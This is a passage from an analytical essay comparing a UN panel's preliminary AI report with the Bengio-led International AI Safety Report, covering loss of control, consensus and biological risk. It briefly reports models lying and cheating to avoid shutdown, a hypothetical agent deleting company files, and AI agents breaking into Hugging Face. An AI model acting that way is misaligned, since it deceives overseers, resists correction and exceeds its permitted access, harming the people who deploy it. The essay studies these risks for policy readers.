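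However, the two teams may not have described the same event. Bengio's team reserved "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain control, while the panel did not define the term. Losing control of "one or more AI agents" could include an agent that deletes a company's files before an engineer stops it. Few experts would deny that such accidents become more likely as companies give agents more freedom. The panel did not mention extinction or how much experts disagree about the likelihood of a loss of control, although documenting disagreements is part of its mandate.

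The UN passage is therefore firmer in tone but claims less. It could still be more useful to a minister who has to decide how to supervise agents this year, because it describes existing weaknesses in oversight.

### What the co-chairs told the press

The co-chairs went further in public than the panel did in its text. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel made no such statement in the body of the preliminary report, where it discussed guarantees only in connection with whether agents follow instructions. It separately warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

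Reuters attributed the broader warning to the whole panel in an article that Business Standard republished as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Readers could easily have taken the chair's wording for a finding that 40 scientists had agreed on.

At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, Ressa called its contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She was describing first-hand the pressure that leads to dilution, and that pressure arose among independent scientists with no government taking part.

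Ressa also described the report as the minimum that all the members agreed on. The panel's disclaimer describes a weaker standard, a broad consensus in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Suppose each of 40 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a contested sentence. All 40 will accept it about 13% of the time, but at least 35 will accept it about 99% of the time. The panel has not published a threshold, but a rule of broad consensus would help explain why the report includes firm statements on loss of control.

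### Scope, evidence or the same people

The UN report is good evidence that a wide remit does not by itself crowd out catastrophic risks. Its executive summary, the part ministers are most likely to see, includes cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel also avoided a danger in the two-report proposal of 2024, which was that the broader report would leave loss of control to the specialist one.

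Biological weapons are the exception, and they support the opposite view. The panel's report covers seven domains, and it gives biological weapons, one of the gravest risks, less space than its box on AI tutoring. Haste could also explain this, since Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

Newer evidence explains the panel's passage on cyberattacks well, but it explains the passage on loss of control less well. The panel cited a 2024 survey for its claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and a 2015 paper for the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Bengio's team could have read both before writing its more reassuring text. The panel's firmer tone probably comes more from its judgement, or from its looser use of the term "loss of control", than from new findings.

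Bengio led both projects, which is the most obvious complication in comparing them. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the February edition. The panel cited that edition on alignment and on the evidence dilemma, and listed it twice in the references. The panel may have found it easier to cover catastrophic risks in a broad report because much of the work had already been done for the narrow one.

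But Bengio's priorities carried over only partly to the UN report. At the briefing he mentioned companies' worries about biological risks, which the panel's text barely covers. Ressa's main concern, on which she has spent her career, is how disinformation harms a society. The report covers this more fully, with a section on how AI can erode "shared reality" and a domain on information and democracy. This suggests that the members' interests helped shape the report, though the panel might have covered disinformation at length under any co-chair.

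The UN panel kept loss of control in its text by consensus, apparently without giving anyone the final say that the International AI Safety Report's chair has. A chair with that authority may therefore be unnecessary when the other authors are independent scientists. One could still be essential when governments are negotiating the text, but neither report provides evidence about that case.

Neither report gives governments approval over its text, and neither makes recommendations. Bengio defended this separation at the United Nations briefing, arguing that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as an example. His argument may be right, but comparing these two reports cannot test it, because both have the same protection. A test would require a report on AI that governments had to approve. Separating Bengio's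 influence from the effect of scope would require a broad report that he had not helped to lead.

### Too much room or too little

Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first. The page count gives little support to the claim about catastrophic risk. The executive summary describes AI-generated child abuse images and deaths linked to chatbots before catastrophic outcomes, and two of the seven domains cover human rights, democracy, culture and children. The complaint about frontier AI in general is stronger, because that subject dominates the opening chapters.

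Someone worried about pandemics could make the opposite objection, that a quarter of a page is too little for biological weapons. This objection has more support in the text, especially since the panel considered the risk poorly understood. By the reasoning Bengio's team used in February, thin evidence is a reason to analyze a subject more.

The panel has since returned to one of the three risks, loss of control. It published a brief on the subject in September, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, although in July it had suggested future briefs on the environment, child safety and governance. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*. The members will have had much longer to write it, so if biological weapons still receive only a paragraph, the breadth of the mandate will be a more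 likely explanation than haste.
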